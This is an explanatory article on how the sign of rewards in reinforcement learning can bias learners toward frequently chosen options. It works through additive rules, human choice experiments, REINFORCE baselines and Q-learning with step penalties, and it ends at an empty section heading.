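# Reward sign in reinforcement learning: how positive totals can favour frequently chosen options

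## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent starts in some state, such as a square of a maze or a position in a game. It takes an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. The rewards are its only guide to which actions are good, and its aim is to choose actions that make the total reward as large as possible.

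The task's designer chooses those numbers. Designers often combine a success reward, which the agent gets for completing the task, with a step penalty, a fixed negative reward for every step it takes. Depending on the sizes of the two, an agent that does the task well may finish with a sum above or below zero. The sign matters a good deal for some learning methods, even though a higher sum is better either way. A sum above zero can keep the agent doing whatever it already does often, good or bad.

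The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a set of probabilities. An option is any action or sequence of actions it can take. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to end, and the total is the plain sum of all the rewards in it.

Tasks can be episodic or continuing. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) distinguishes them by which rewards count towards which behaviour. In an episodic task, the agent can reach a state that ends the attempt, and rewards after the restart do not count towards what it did before. A continuing task has no end, so every reward can count towards all earlier behaviour.

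The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Knox and Stone observe that γ is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the rewards. Many agents keep value estimates, which are current guesses of the return from choosing an option in a given state.

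### Two routes to one goal

Suppose two routes lead to a goal. The agent knows the 8-step route well but has rarely or never tried the 5-step route. Each step gives a reward of −1. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, the familiar route has a total of 10 − 8 = +2 and the short one 10 − 5 = +5. If reaching the goal gives no reward, the totals are −8 and −5. The totals are positive in the first version and negative in the second, but the short route's total is 3 higher in both, so an agent that knew all the totals would behave identically.

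The version without a success reward is an ordinary way to specify a task. Knox and Stone give a nearly identical example of a simple reward function for reaching a goal, with a reward of 0 for the step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other step.

Suppose every available option has a positive total, and the agent has so far mostly chosen one of them. Under certain learning rules, each further try of that option makes the agent more likely to choose it again, or at least gives it no reason to look elsewhere, even if another option would earn more. These rules give zero a meaning it doesn't have in the task itself, because they use it as a point of comparison, either as the starting guess for options the agent hasn't tried or as the line between strengthening a choice and weakening it.

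A learner that discounts responds to the return, whose sign can differ from the total's. At γ = 0.9, the familiar route with its success reward of 10 has a return of about −0.9 at the start, because discounting reduces the distant 10 to 4.8 but reduces the early penalties much less. The short route's return is about +2.5. "Positive total" is therefore a slightly imprecise statement of the condition, although it is exact when γ = 1.

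### What earns most and what learning finds

The behaviour that earns the most under the given rewards may differ from the behaviour a particular learning method arrives at. In the two-route example, the short route always earns the most, and the reward sign can affect only which route the method learns.

A very simple learner shows how this happens. It treats each route as a single choice, starts both value estimates at zero, and always picks the higher one. By chance it walks the familiar route first. In the version that gives +10 for success, the walk brings a total of +2, so the estimate for that route rises above zero and the agent never tries the short route, which is still at zero. In the version that gives no reward for success, the same walk brings −8. The untried route then looks better, so the agent tries it, receives −5, and stays with it. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026)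 describe the same process one step at a time in grid mazes in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. When every move is penalised and all estimates start equal, the moves the agent has made come to look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries those until it finds the goal.

Other methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly, using the policy-gradient update, which strengthens a choice in proportion to the reward that followed it. Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods*, gives an example with two choices, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.96 and another that does so with probability 0.94. Nearly every try earns a reward, so nearly every try raises the score of the option the agent just chose and lowers the score of the other. In Van Roy's simulation, the probability of choosing the better option fluctuates widely and does not reliably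 settle. The update is still correct on average, and very small steps can slowly bring the agent to the better option. The rewards rank the two options correctly, and the problem comes entirely from learning from one try at a time.

In real applications, the sign of the reward often affects both questions at once. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trained a recommender system to build a path of up to ten items that leads a user from present tastes towards something new, e.g. from science fiction to comedy. Each extra item added a positive amount to the reward on average. Within a few hundred updates, the policy produced nearly identical paths of maximum length for every user.

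Longer paths did earn more, and Hou and colleagues accept that the best policy may well produce them. They write that the problem lies in "the optimization trajectory, not the optimum itself". Early in training, sampled paths differ in length much more often than in quality, so the agent learns to keep going before it learns what to recommend, and it gets stuck with long, poor paths. When Hou and colleagues subtracted the average step reward from each step, the final policy performed better and its paths had more reasonable lengths. This is decent evidence that the first policy had not found what earned most, though the subtraction also changed the rewards in a way that takes some arithmetic to see.

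### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds the same constant c, positive or negative, to every reward. In a task that never ends, the agent collects an extra c now, an extra c one step later, which counts as γc, and so on. For γ below 1 its return changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With c = −1 and γ = 0.9, this comes to −10, whatever the agent does and wherever it starts. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) derives the same result from the best achievable value of each choice. If all these values change by the same amount k, then k must equal c + γk, so k = c/(1 − γ).

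Continuing tasks are therefore useful for isolating an effect on learning, since adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns most. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that Naik and colleagues found such an effect in 2024. DQN, a standard method that estimates values with a neural network, did badly on two small continuing tasks when they added a constant to all the rewards.

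Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, explain how the direction of the shift can matter. A new network's value estimates start near zero, so it underestimates untried choices if the designer has raised all the true values and overestimates them if the designer has lowered those values. In their maze, where the agent was rewarded only for reaching the far corner, a negative shift made it learn to reach the goal much faster. Their argument uses the formula for tasks that never end, and the maze does end. But the shortest route is best with or without the penalty, so the shift seems to have improved learning rather than changed which route is best.

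In an episode of T steps the extra payments stop when the episode does. The shift is what remains of c/(1 − γ) after taking away everything from step T onwards:

c/(1 − γ) − γ^T · c/(1 − γ) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 1 it is simply cT. Either way it depends on T. With c = −1 and γ = 0.9, an 8-step episode loses about 5.7 and a 5-step episode about 4.1. Without discounting, the two routes (with the success reward of 10 and the step penalty of 1) come out like this:

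| Constant added to every reward | Familiar route, 8 steps | Short route, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | 0 |
| 0 | +2 | +5 |
| +1 | +10 | +10 |
| +2 | +18 | +15 |

A constant of +1 cancels the step penalty, so the two routes tie. A constant of +2 makes each step worth +1, so the longer route has the higher total. An agent that takes the longer route is behaving correctly, because the designer has changed the task. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) state in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that, in general, subtracting enough from every reward makes it best to end the episode as fast as possible, while adding enough makes it best to avoid ending it.

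People can make this change without noticing. The 2020 blog post takes a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and subtracts 1 from every reward. In theory, the agent keeps receiving −1 forever after it reaches the goal, which preserves the ranking. In practice, the software ends the episode at the goal, so the agent avoids the later penalties and the task becomes reaching the goal quickly, which may be what the designer wanted.

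Some designers use the effect on purpose. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes a program that infers agents' rewards from judgements of their behaviour. In a landing task, where the end of an episode usually meant success, the experimenters forced all the rewards to be negative so that the agent would not prolong the episode. Their other two tasks had a fixed length, so adding a constant to every reward would change every episode's total by the same amount, and they could make the rewards positive simply because they preferred to.

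Experiments with shifted rewards are hard to interpret when runs vary in length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts the settings of a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, while it runs. Adding a constant between +1 and +5 to the reward always made the tuned algorithm slower, and on problems above size 50 the agent failed completely. The experiment tested shifts as an aid to exploration, and too little exploration may well be part of the explanation. But a slow run has more steps and collects the constant more often, so the shift also rewards slowness. The subtraction in *ProRL* is ambiguous in the same way. It takes more from long paths than from short ones, so it changes both which paths earn the most reward and how the policy learns.

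The rewards of an episodic task can be shifted without changing how policies rank. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to rewards preserve the optimal policies in general. The designer gives each state a number, its potential, and adds to each reward γ times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Over an episode, these additions cancel in the return except for a term fixed by the starting state, provided that the end has potential zero. De Asis and colleagues apply this to a constant. If the designer subtracts b from every other reward, the last reward has to fall by b/(1 − γ), as though the agent had stayed in the final state and kept losing b on every step forever. Every return then falls by b/(1 − γ), however long the episode.

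With the ranking secured, De Asis and colleagues also tested the effect on learning in episodes. The agent estimated b as it learned, to centre its values around zero. In a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of −1 per step, centring clearly sped up learning. In the same grid with a single +1 at the end, it made little difference. Centring rewards of −1 means raising them, so the first result counts against the idea that lower rewards always help.

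At γ = 1 we can't divide by 1 − γ, and the safe change is simply to subtract a fixed amount once, when the episode ends. Lowering the success reward from 10 to 0 did this to both routes, so the gap between them stayed at 3. It worked because both routes always reach the goal. If some episodes ended without success, the same amount would have to be subtracted at those endings too.

Suppose the short route reaches the goal only half the time and otherwise ends in a ditch, also after 5 steps. If the success reward is 10, the short route now averages 0, so the familiar route, at +2, is better. If the success reward is 0, the short route is better, averaging −5 against the familiar route's −8. The two routes are equal at a success reward of 6, and below that, saving three steps outweighs the risk of failure. With no success reward, an agent that can end the episode on its first step gets its best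 total, −1, by doing so.

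## Early learning rules that strengthen whatever was tried

An agent can judge a route by the average or the sum of the rewards it has received for taking it. Only the sum depends on how often the agent has taken the route. Suppose the agent has taken the 8-step route 100 times at +2 and the 5-step route 10 times at +5. The short route has the higher average, 5 compared with 2, but the long route has the higher sum, 200 compared with 50, only because the agent has taken it more often.

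If reaching the goal gives no reward, the totals are −8 for the long route and −5 for the short one, and the sums are −800 and −50. The short route now has the higher sum, but again mostly because of how often the agent took each route. If it had instead taken the short route 100 times and the long one 10 times, the sums would be −500 and −80, and the long route would look better. Adding up totals therefore favours familiar options when the totals are positive and unfamiliar ones when they are negative, regardless of which option is better.

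An agent that always takes the route with the higher sum of rewards will keep taking the leading route if the totals are positive. If they are negative, it keeps switching between routes, because each trip lowers the sum of the route it took, and the two sums fall together. With a reward of −8 for the long route and −5 for the short one, the agent ends up taking the long route on 5 of every 13 tries. This is better than taking the long route every time, but an agent that compared average rewards would stop taking it.

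### Adding payoffs to propensities

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used an additive rule to model how people change their play over repeated rounds of simple economic games. Each option has a number called its propensity. When a player chooses an option and receives a payoff x, the rule adds x to that option's propensity and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of choosing an option is its propensity divided by the sum of all the propensities. The rule is based on the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that people and animals tend to repeat choices that have led to good outcomes.

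The rule only makes sense if propensities stay positive. With propensities of −800 and −50, it would give the long route a probability of 800/850, or 94%, even though its propensity is lower. The lowest payoff in the games Roth and Erev simulated was zero, so choosing an option could never make it less likely.

The rule can still raise the probability of the better option on average, even when most single tries lower it. Suppose the propensities are 9 for the long route and 1 for the short one, with totals of +2 and +5. Nine times in ten the agent takes the long route, the propensities become 11 and 1, and the short route's probability falls from 10% to 8.3%. One time in ten it takes the short route, the propensities become 9 and 6, and the probability rises to 40%. The short route's average probability after one try is therefore 11.5%, up from 10%.

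In one version of their model, Roth and Erev removed any option whose probability of being chosen fell below 1%. They pointed out that a player might then happen to choose an inferior option with a small positive payoff and repeat it until all the others had been removed.

If the propensities start at 9 for the long route and 1 for the short one, the short route disappears once the agent takes the long one 46 times in a row, which has a probability of about 29%. If the success reward is raised from 10 to 20, the totals become +12 for the long route and +15 for the short one. The short route is still better by 3, but it now disappears after only eight long routes in a row, which has a probability of about 77%. The size of the positive totals therefore matters as well as their sign.

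Roth and Erev's other versions prevent this by giving 5% or 10% of each payoff to neighbouring options, so those options still get tried. Even so, the starting point mattered a good deal in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Experimenters had run the game in four countries. When Roth and Erev started their simulated players from the early choices people had made in each country, the simulated choices diverged between countries in much the same way as the people's had.

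### Forgetting and the decay rule

A sum can grow without limit, so later models let old payoffs fade. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, found that adding forgetting improved predictions of how people play. Psychologists call the resulting rule the decay rule. On every trial, it multiplies all the scores by a number A between 0 and 1, then adds the new payoff to the score of the chosen option:

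new score = A × old score + payoff (chosen option)
new score = A × old score (every other option).

The usual alternative is the delta rule, which moves the chosen option's score a fixed fraction α of the way towards the latest payoff:

new score = old score + α × (payoff − old score).

The delta rule tracks an average of past payoffs and the decay rule tracks a sum, both giving recent payoffs more weight. Both rules are usually combined with a softmax choice rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to a multiple of its score. Softmax accepts negative scores, so a learner that uses the decay rule can also learn from penalties.

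Forgetting makes the sums smaller but does not remove the bias. If A = 0.85 and an agent takes the long route on ten of every eleven tries, totals of +2 for the long route and +5 for the short one give scores that fluctuate around 12 and 3. With totals of −8 and −5, the scores fluctuate around −48 and −3.

Some models combine the two rules, and in these the sign of payoffs matters even though the models don't add payoffs up. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* uses the delta rule for the option a person has just chosen and shrinks the values of the others towards zero. This improved the model's fit to people's choices. Suppose the values of unchosen options shrink by 10% per turn. If an agent correctly values the short route at 5 but then takes the long one for nine turns, its value for the short route falls to 1.9, below the long route's 2. With penalties, shrinking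 towards zero raises an option's value. If an agent has settled on the short route at −5, its value for the long route rises from −8 to −4.7 in five turns, and the long route looks better again.

### Reward frequency and repetition in people

People's choices also seem to depend on how often an option has paid. In *A Case of Divergent Predictions Made by Delta and Decay Rule Learning* (Worthy, Otto and colleagues, 2018), 33 students each made 150 choices for rewards of 1 or 0. On 100 trials they chose between A, which paid off 65% of the time, and B, which paid off 35% of the time. On the other 50 they chose between C (75%) and D (25%). They chose A on 72% of its trials and C on 70%, so the average student got roughly 47 rewards from A and 26 from C, although C paid off more often per try.

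The students then chose between A and C for the first time. A learner that averages rewards should lean towards C, and one that adds them up should lean towards A. The students took C only 40% of the time. Thirty percent of them took A on more than 70% of these trials, and 15% took C that often. The decay rule fitted 28 of the 33 students better than the delta rule did, but it still left much of the variation in choices unexplained. The students kept receiving feedback during this test, so they could have kept learning.

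A year later, the same five researchers again found that most participants preferred A to C (Don, Otto and colleagues, 2019, *Learning reward frequency over reward probability*). They compared the two rules with simpler and more complex models, including some that represent uncertainty. Overall, the models that add up rewards gave the best account.

I think one number from the 2018 experiment doesn't fit either rule.

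When the students chose between C and B, they took C only 43% of the time. B had been rewarded less often per try than C and had also produced fewer total rewards before the test, roughly 10 against 26. With forgetting, the fitted decay scores for B and C were almost equal, which could explain indifference but hardly a preference for B. The students had seen B on twice as many trials as C, so familiarity may have contributed to their preference.

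Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that choosing an option makes a person more likely to choose it again in the same setting, regardless of the reward it gave. They ran nine tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six older datasets with another 350. Participants first learned about options in fixed groups and then chose between options from different groups.

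In one task, 49 participants saw one pair of options 50 times and another pair 30 times. The better option in each pair paid off 70% of the time, so a preference between those two options could not come from their reward rates. Other tasks showed both pairs 30 times but made one choice easier. For example, one pair paid off 70% and 50% of the time, and the other 70% and 20%. The better option is easier to identify when the alternative pays off only 20% of the time, so people are likely to choose it more often while learning. Across the datasets, people later tended to prefer the options they had chosen more often, rate their value higher and feel less uncertain about that value.

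Wagner and colleagues' model gives each option a repetition bias as well as a value estimate, and the probability of choosing an option depends on the sum of the two. Each choice moves the chosen option's bias a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 and moves the other options' biases the same fraction of the way towards 0. The size of this change doesn't depend on the reward, so choosing an option that always gives −8 strengthens its bias as much as choosing one that gives +2. The model beat every alternative they tested, but those were mainly models in which people rescale rewards within a group, and the decay rule wasn't among them.

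When rewards are positive, the effects of repetition and total reward are hard to separate, because an option chosen more often also yields more reward in total. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, designed two tasks to separate them. One varied an option's value independently of how often participants chose it. In the other, participants followed instructions about what to choose and received no external reward. After several days of training, participants showed stronger habits for the options they had chosen more often, and the researchers concluded that habits may form without external reward. If so, part of people's preference for familiar options does not come from positive totals, and penalties would not necessarily remove it.

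Showing people what the other option would have paid doesn't necessarily stop them from staying with their earlier choice. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022), 525 people chose 100 times between a certain 250 points and a gamble on 500 points or nothing. The gamble's chance of paying off rose steadily from 1% to 100% for some participants and fell from 100% to 1% for others. Over the whole run, the gamble and the certain payment were worth about the same. Participants took the gamble on 55% of trials when its chances were falling but on only 35% when they were rising. In the rising condition, they stayed with the certain payment well after the gamble had become the better choice, even if they could see what the gamble would have paid.

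### Changing the sign of people's payoffs

*The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs* (Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 1999) is the most direct test of reward sign in humans. It builds on an experiment that Bereby-Meyer and Erev published the year before. Participants guessed 500 times which of two events would happen. One event had a 70% chance every time, so the best policy was to guess it every time. The experimenters varied only the payoffs for right and wrong guesses. The 1999 study added two more pairs of payoffs, tested on 28 students, and adjusted their starting money so that both groups had the same overall incentives.

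| Payoff for a right / wrong guess | Average payoff for guessing the likelier / rarer event | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 2.8 / 1.2 | slower |
| 2 / −2 | 0.8 / −0.8 | faster |
| 0 / −4 | −1.2 / −2.8 | faster |
| 6 / 2 | 4.8 / 3.2 | slower |
| −2 / −6 | −3.2 / −4.8 | slower |

Making all the payoffs negative was not enough to speed up learning. In the last two rows, students who lost points on every trial did no better than students who gained points on every trial, and both groups did about as well as the people with payoffs of 4 and 0. The first three rows alone look like good evidence that penalties help, since people in those rows learned most slowly when they couldn't lose anything.

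Erev and colleagues also found a small effect in a two-player game with 56 students. Students chose the option with the better results so far 63.2% of the time when they could win 1 point or nothing, and 67.9% of the time when the payoffs were 0.5 and −0.5. This fits the conclusion in the title of *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, since people who explore more are less likely to stay with the first thing they tried.

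To explain the early results, Erev and colleagues used a model in which people add up payoffs after subtracting a reference point, which starts at zero and moves slowly towards recent payoffs. With payoffs of 4 and 0, both guesses at first look like gains, so both grow stronger and learning is slow. But the model also predicts a large difference between the 6 / 2 and −2 / −6 conditions, which the students didn't show. With payoffs of 104 and 100, it predicts nearly random choices even after 500 trials, which is hard to believe. Versions in which people adjust faster when payoffs are far from the reference point did better.

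One possible explanation was that zero matters only if it is among the payoffs people see. Erev and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 18 students each by mixing in 50 trials that always paid zero, but the added trials made no difference.

### The REINFORCE update

Machine learning has its own version of the reference point, called a baseline, and it is easiest to understand from the learning rule it modifies. Ronald Williams published that rule, REINFORCE, in 1992. It is the policy-gradient update in its simplest form. The agent doesn't store sums or averages of what its options have paid. It has a preference score θ for each option, and a softmax policy turns the scores into probabilities:

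π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ(b) over all options b).

Van Roy derives the update in a few lines. Let r(a) be the average total from option a. The policy's average total is then

J = Σ π(a) r(a).

To improve the policy, the agent needs to know how J changes as the scores change. This is the gradient of J, written ∇J. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ln π(a),

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a).

The last expression is an average over the options the agent draws from its policy, so the agent can estimate the gradient by drawing one option A, observing its total R, and computing R ∇ln π(A). These estimates are right on average, though any single one may be far off. The agent multiplies each estimate by a step size α and adds the result to its scores.

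For a softmax policy, raising the score of A by a small amount raises ln π(A) by 1 − π(A) times that amount. Raising the score of another option b lowers ln π(A) by π(b) times that amount. The update is therefore

θ(A) changes by +αR(1 − π(A))
θ(b) changes by −αRπ(b), for every other option b.

A positive R makes the option the agent has just drawn more likely, even if the others are better, and a negative R makes it less likely, even if it is the best. The factor 1 − π(A) makes the change smaller for options the agent already draws often.

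Now let the agent take the long route with probability 0.9 and the short one with probability 0.1, with a step size of 0.1. Suppose the totals are +2 and +5. If the agent draws the long route, that route's score rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the short route's score falls by 0.02, so the long route's lead grows by 0.04. If the agent draws the short route, the scores move by 0.1 × 5 × 0.9 = 0.45 each and the lead shrinks by 0.9. The average change in the lead is

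0.9 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.054.

With totals of −8 and −5, drawing the long route cuts its lead by 0.16. Drawing the short route increases the lead by 0.9, because the agent has received a penalty and the update weakens whatever came before it. The average change is

0.9 × (−0.16) + 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.054.

The average change is therefore the same in both versions and favours the short route, but the individual updates differ. With positive totals, nine draws in ten move the agent slightly the wrong way, and a rare large correction more than makes up for them. The pattern reverses when totals are negative, as nine draws in ten move the agent the right way and a rare large error undoes part of the progress.

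This affects how long the agent keeps choosing the same route. If the probabilities never changed, the chance of drawing the long route ten times in a row would be 0.9^10, or about 0.35. With totals of +2 and +5, each draw of the long route makes another more likely, and the chance rises to about 0.40. With totals of −8 and −5, each draw makes another less likely, and the chance falls to about 0.006.

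Penalties can also make the agent less likely to choose the short route, even though it is the better one. If the agent happens to draw the short route first, negative totals lower that route's probability from 10% to about 4%, whereas positive totals would raise it to about 21%. The agent then needs further penalties on the long route to raise the short route's probability again.

A positive total does little harm in this example because +2 is small. Ten long walks in a row add only about 0.35 to the long route's lead, and one short walk would then reduce it by more than 0.9. With a success reward of 100, the totals are +92 and +95. One long walk would then cut the short route's probability from 10% to 1.7%, while one short walk would instead reduce the long route's lead by 17.1. The average change in the lead is still −0.054, but single updates are so large that the average is a poor guide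 to what will happen to any one agent.

### Subtracting a baseline

The standard remedy is to subtract a number b, called the baseline, from the total R before updating the scores. A total then strengthens an option only if it is above b.

Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the reward baseline to Richard Sutton's 1984 work. Sutton added a comparison term, or baseline, to several learning rules and argued that it should speed up learning in "unbalanced" tasks, roughly those whose rewards lie mostly on one side of zero. He suggested using the average reward, which was intuitive and worked well, but he gave no analytical reason for it. Williams showed in 1988 that a baseline introduces no bias, as it leaves the average update unchanged.

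The proof is short. Subtracting b changes the average update by −αb times the average of ∇ln π(A), and that average is zero:

Σ π(a) ∇ln π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so no change in the scores can alter their sum. The argument holds only if b doesn't depend on the option the agent has just drawn, since otherwise b couldn't come outside the sum. It can depend on anything that happened before the draw, such as the running average of past rewards, which Van Roy uses. In his example, where the options give rewards 96% and 94% of the time, this baseline made the agent settle reliably on the better option at a reasonable speed.

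For the two routes, lowering the success reward from 10 to 0 does exactly what a fixed baseline of 10 would do, so the two versions are the same task with different baselines. Other baselines do better than either:

| Baseline subtracted from +2 and +5 | Change in the long route's lead after a long walk | After a short walk | Average change | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.04 | −0.90 | −0.054 | 0.080 |
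| 10 | −0.16 | +0.90 | −0.054 | 0.101 |
| 2.3 | −0.006 | −0.486 | −0.054 | 0.021 |
| 4.7 | −0.054 | −0.054 | −0.054 | 0 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the change from its mean, so it measures how noisy single updates are. The baseline of 2.3 is Sutton's average reward, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5. With this baseline, a long walk makes the agent slightly less likely to choose the long route, and a short walk makes it much more likely to choose the short one, so every draw moves the agent toward the short route.

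The baseline of 4.7 comes from a formula that Peter Dayan published in 1990 for choices between two options. The formula multiplies each option's average reward by the probability of the other option and adds the results, which gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2. Each route's total never varies in this example, so this baseline removes all the noise and every draw moves the lead by exactly −0.054. In Dayan's experiments, it also performed better than the average reward.

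Weaver and Tao studied which constant baseline gives the least variance when an action also affects later rewards. They proved that this baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In a system with three states, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average at 0.99. So Sutton's intuition was right for discount factors near 1, although Dayan had shown that it fails for single choices between two options.

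Weaver and Tao's larger experiments cover both signs. In one, the agent pushed a puck towards a target and received minus the puck's distance from the target as the reward, which is never positive. In the other, the agent swung a two-link arm and received the height of its tip, which is never negative. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline made learning more consistent in both, so a baseline was useful even with negative rewards. On the arm, most of the 100 agents with a baseline reached an average reward of just over 1.2, matching the best controller Weaver and Tao could design by hand. The agents without a baseline reached that level far less reliably.

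Researchers of the period mostly treated the choice of baseline as a question of noise. Williams wrote in 1992 that he had found "no basis for choosing among various choices of reinforcement baseline". Weaver and Tao proposed variance as a basis and took it as settled that baselines introduce no bias. They also corrected a 1998 analysis by Marbach and Tsitsiklis, which had suggested that any baseline other than the average reward would introduce a bias. The supposed bias term is zero, for the same reason as in the proof above.

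The two versions of the route task also differ in ways that variance doesn't capture. The version with negative totals has slightly higher variance, 0.101 against 0.080, but its chance of ten long walks in a row is only about 0.006, against 0.40 with positive totals. Variance measures the size of the noise in one update, but each update also changes what the agent will try next, and a long enough run of bad luck can leave it on the wrong option.

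## Zero starting values and penalties for every action

In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps a table with a value estimate for every action in every state, rather than adjusting action probabilities directly. In the simplest form, it always takes the action with the highest estimate and picks at random between equal ones. Its early choices therefore depend on the table's starting values, which programmers often set to zero.

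Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes one entry in the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the new state. The reward plus the discounted value of that estimate gives a new estimate of the return, and the old entry moves towards it as in the delta rule, with learning rate α. If an action always has the same result, α can be 1, and the new estimate replaces the old one. No rewards follow the goal, so its value stays at zero.

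A starting value is optimistic if it is at least as high as the best return the agent could get after that action, and pessimistic if it is lower. Zero is optimistic when all returns are negative and pessimistic when they are positive.

### The two routes, one step at a time

The simple learner in the first section judged each route by its total, so a first walk totalling +2 kept it from ever trying the short route, while a first walk totalling −8 made it try that route next. Q-learning updates one step at a time, so the success reward takes several walks to affect the estimates at the fork between the routes.

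Suppose γ and α are both 1, the success reward is 10, and the step penalty is 1. When the agent first walks the long route, its first step earns −1 and leads to a state whose estimate is still 0, so the long route's entry at the fork becomes −1. Only the entry for the last step includes the 10. The short route's entry is still 0, which is higher, so the agent takes the short route next.

The agent keeps switching between the routes, and each walk lowers the chosen route's entry at the fork by 1. Each walk also moves the effect of the success reward one step back from the goal. This effect reaches the fork on the fifth walk along the short route, before the agent has taken the long route eight times, and the agent then stays with the short route. Although both totals are positive, the agent still finds the better route because only penalties affect the entries at the fork at first.

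Without the step penalty, the agent can settle on the long route. If the only reward is 10 at the goal and γ is 0.9, both entries at the fork stay at 0 for several walks, and the agent chooses at random. There is a 19% chance that it takes the long route eight times before taking the short one five times. The long route's entry then rises to 4.8, and the agent never again takes the short route, which is worth 6.6.

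If we keep only the step penalty and set γ back to 1, the entries for the two routes fall together until the short route's entry stops at −5. The long route's entry keeps falling to −6, and from then on the agent always takes the short route.

### Finding the goal for the first time

Every walk in the two-route example ends at the goal, but in a larger task an agent may wander for a very long time before getting there. Steven Whitehead showed in 1991 that Q-learning with no prior knowledge can amount to a random walk until the agent first reaches the goal, and that the average number of moves this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

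Koenig and Simmons (1992), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning Applied to Finding Shortest Paths*, proved that a small change, either penalising every action or starting with high value estimates, removes this problem. The fullest account is Koenig's *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997), which compares two ways of describing the same task. The goal-reward version gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other action. The action-penalty version gives −1 for every action, including the one that reaches the goal.

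With the goal reward and zero starting values, nothing in the table changes until the agent reaches the goal. Each update gives 0 + γ × 0, which is the value already there. The table therefore holds no record of which actions the agent has tried, so the agent chooses at random. If it broke ties by a fixed rule instead, it could go in circles forever.

One of Koenig's examples is a chain of n states with the start at one end and the goal at the other. In every state between the two, one action moves the agent forward and another sends it back to the start. A random walk takes 3 × 2^(n−2) − 2 moves on average to reach the goal. That is 46 moves for 6 states and 786,430 for 20 states, where the shortest path takes 19.

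With a penalty of 1 for every action, the value of each action the agent tries falls below the values of those it hasn't tried. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons trace an agent that breaks every tie the wrong way in the chain of 6 states. It tries going back to the start once in each middle state, does so a second time in the second state, and reaches the goal after 21 moves.

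Avoiding the actions the agent has tried most often would not be enough on its own. Koenig also analyses Edge Counting, a method that subtracts 1 from an action's score each time the agent takes it and always picks the action with the highest score. The additive rules of the previous section become Edge Counting when every action has a reward of −1, because the sum of an action's rewards is then minus the number of times the agent has taken it. If ties are broken unfavourably, Edge Counting needs 3 × 2^(n−2) − 2 moves on the chain, the same as the random walk's average.

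Q-learning does better because each new estimate includes the best estimate in the next state. As the agent keeps passing through the start, the estimates there fall, which lowers the estimate of any action that leads back to it. The penalties add up to a rough measure of distance from the goal, which a count of past tries does not provide.

In general, the number of moves is O(ed), or at most a constant times e × d, where e is the total number of actions across all states and d is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest goal. With n states, d is at most n − 1, and e is at most n² if no two actions in a state lead to the same place, so the bound becomes O(n³).

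No method that starts without knowledge of the task can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor. Koenig and Simmons prove this with a chain in which each state has one action leading forward and others leading back to every earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and has to walk forward again after each one. This takes at least (n³ − n)/6 moves, or 1,330 for 20 states.

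A better method can still reduce the number of moves on particular tasks. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) describe an agent that explores actions in the same order as Q-learning but draws a map and takes the shortest known path to the next unexplored action. In one family of tasks with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 moves, while the mapping agent never needs more than 3,974. They add that knowing something about the layout in advance can also reduce the number of moves.

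These proofs require a finite number of states, actions that always have the same result, and a goal the agent can reach from wherever it is. The agent must also recognise its current state and know when it has reached the goal. The bounds cover only the first arrival at the goal, and learning the shortest route may take much longer. Several researchers had reported good results with a method that Whitehead had shown could be impractically slow. Koenig uses the bounds to explain this difference, arguing that performance depends heavily on the choice of rewards and starting values.

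### Starting above zero

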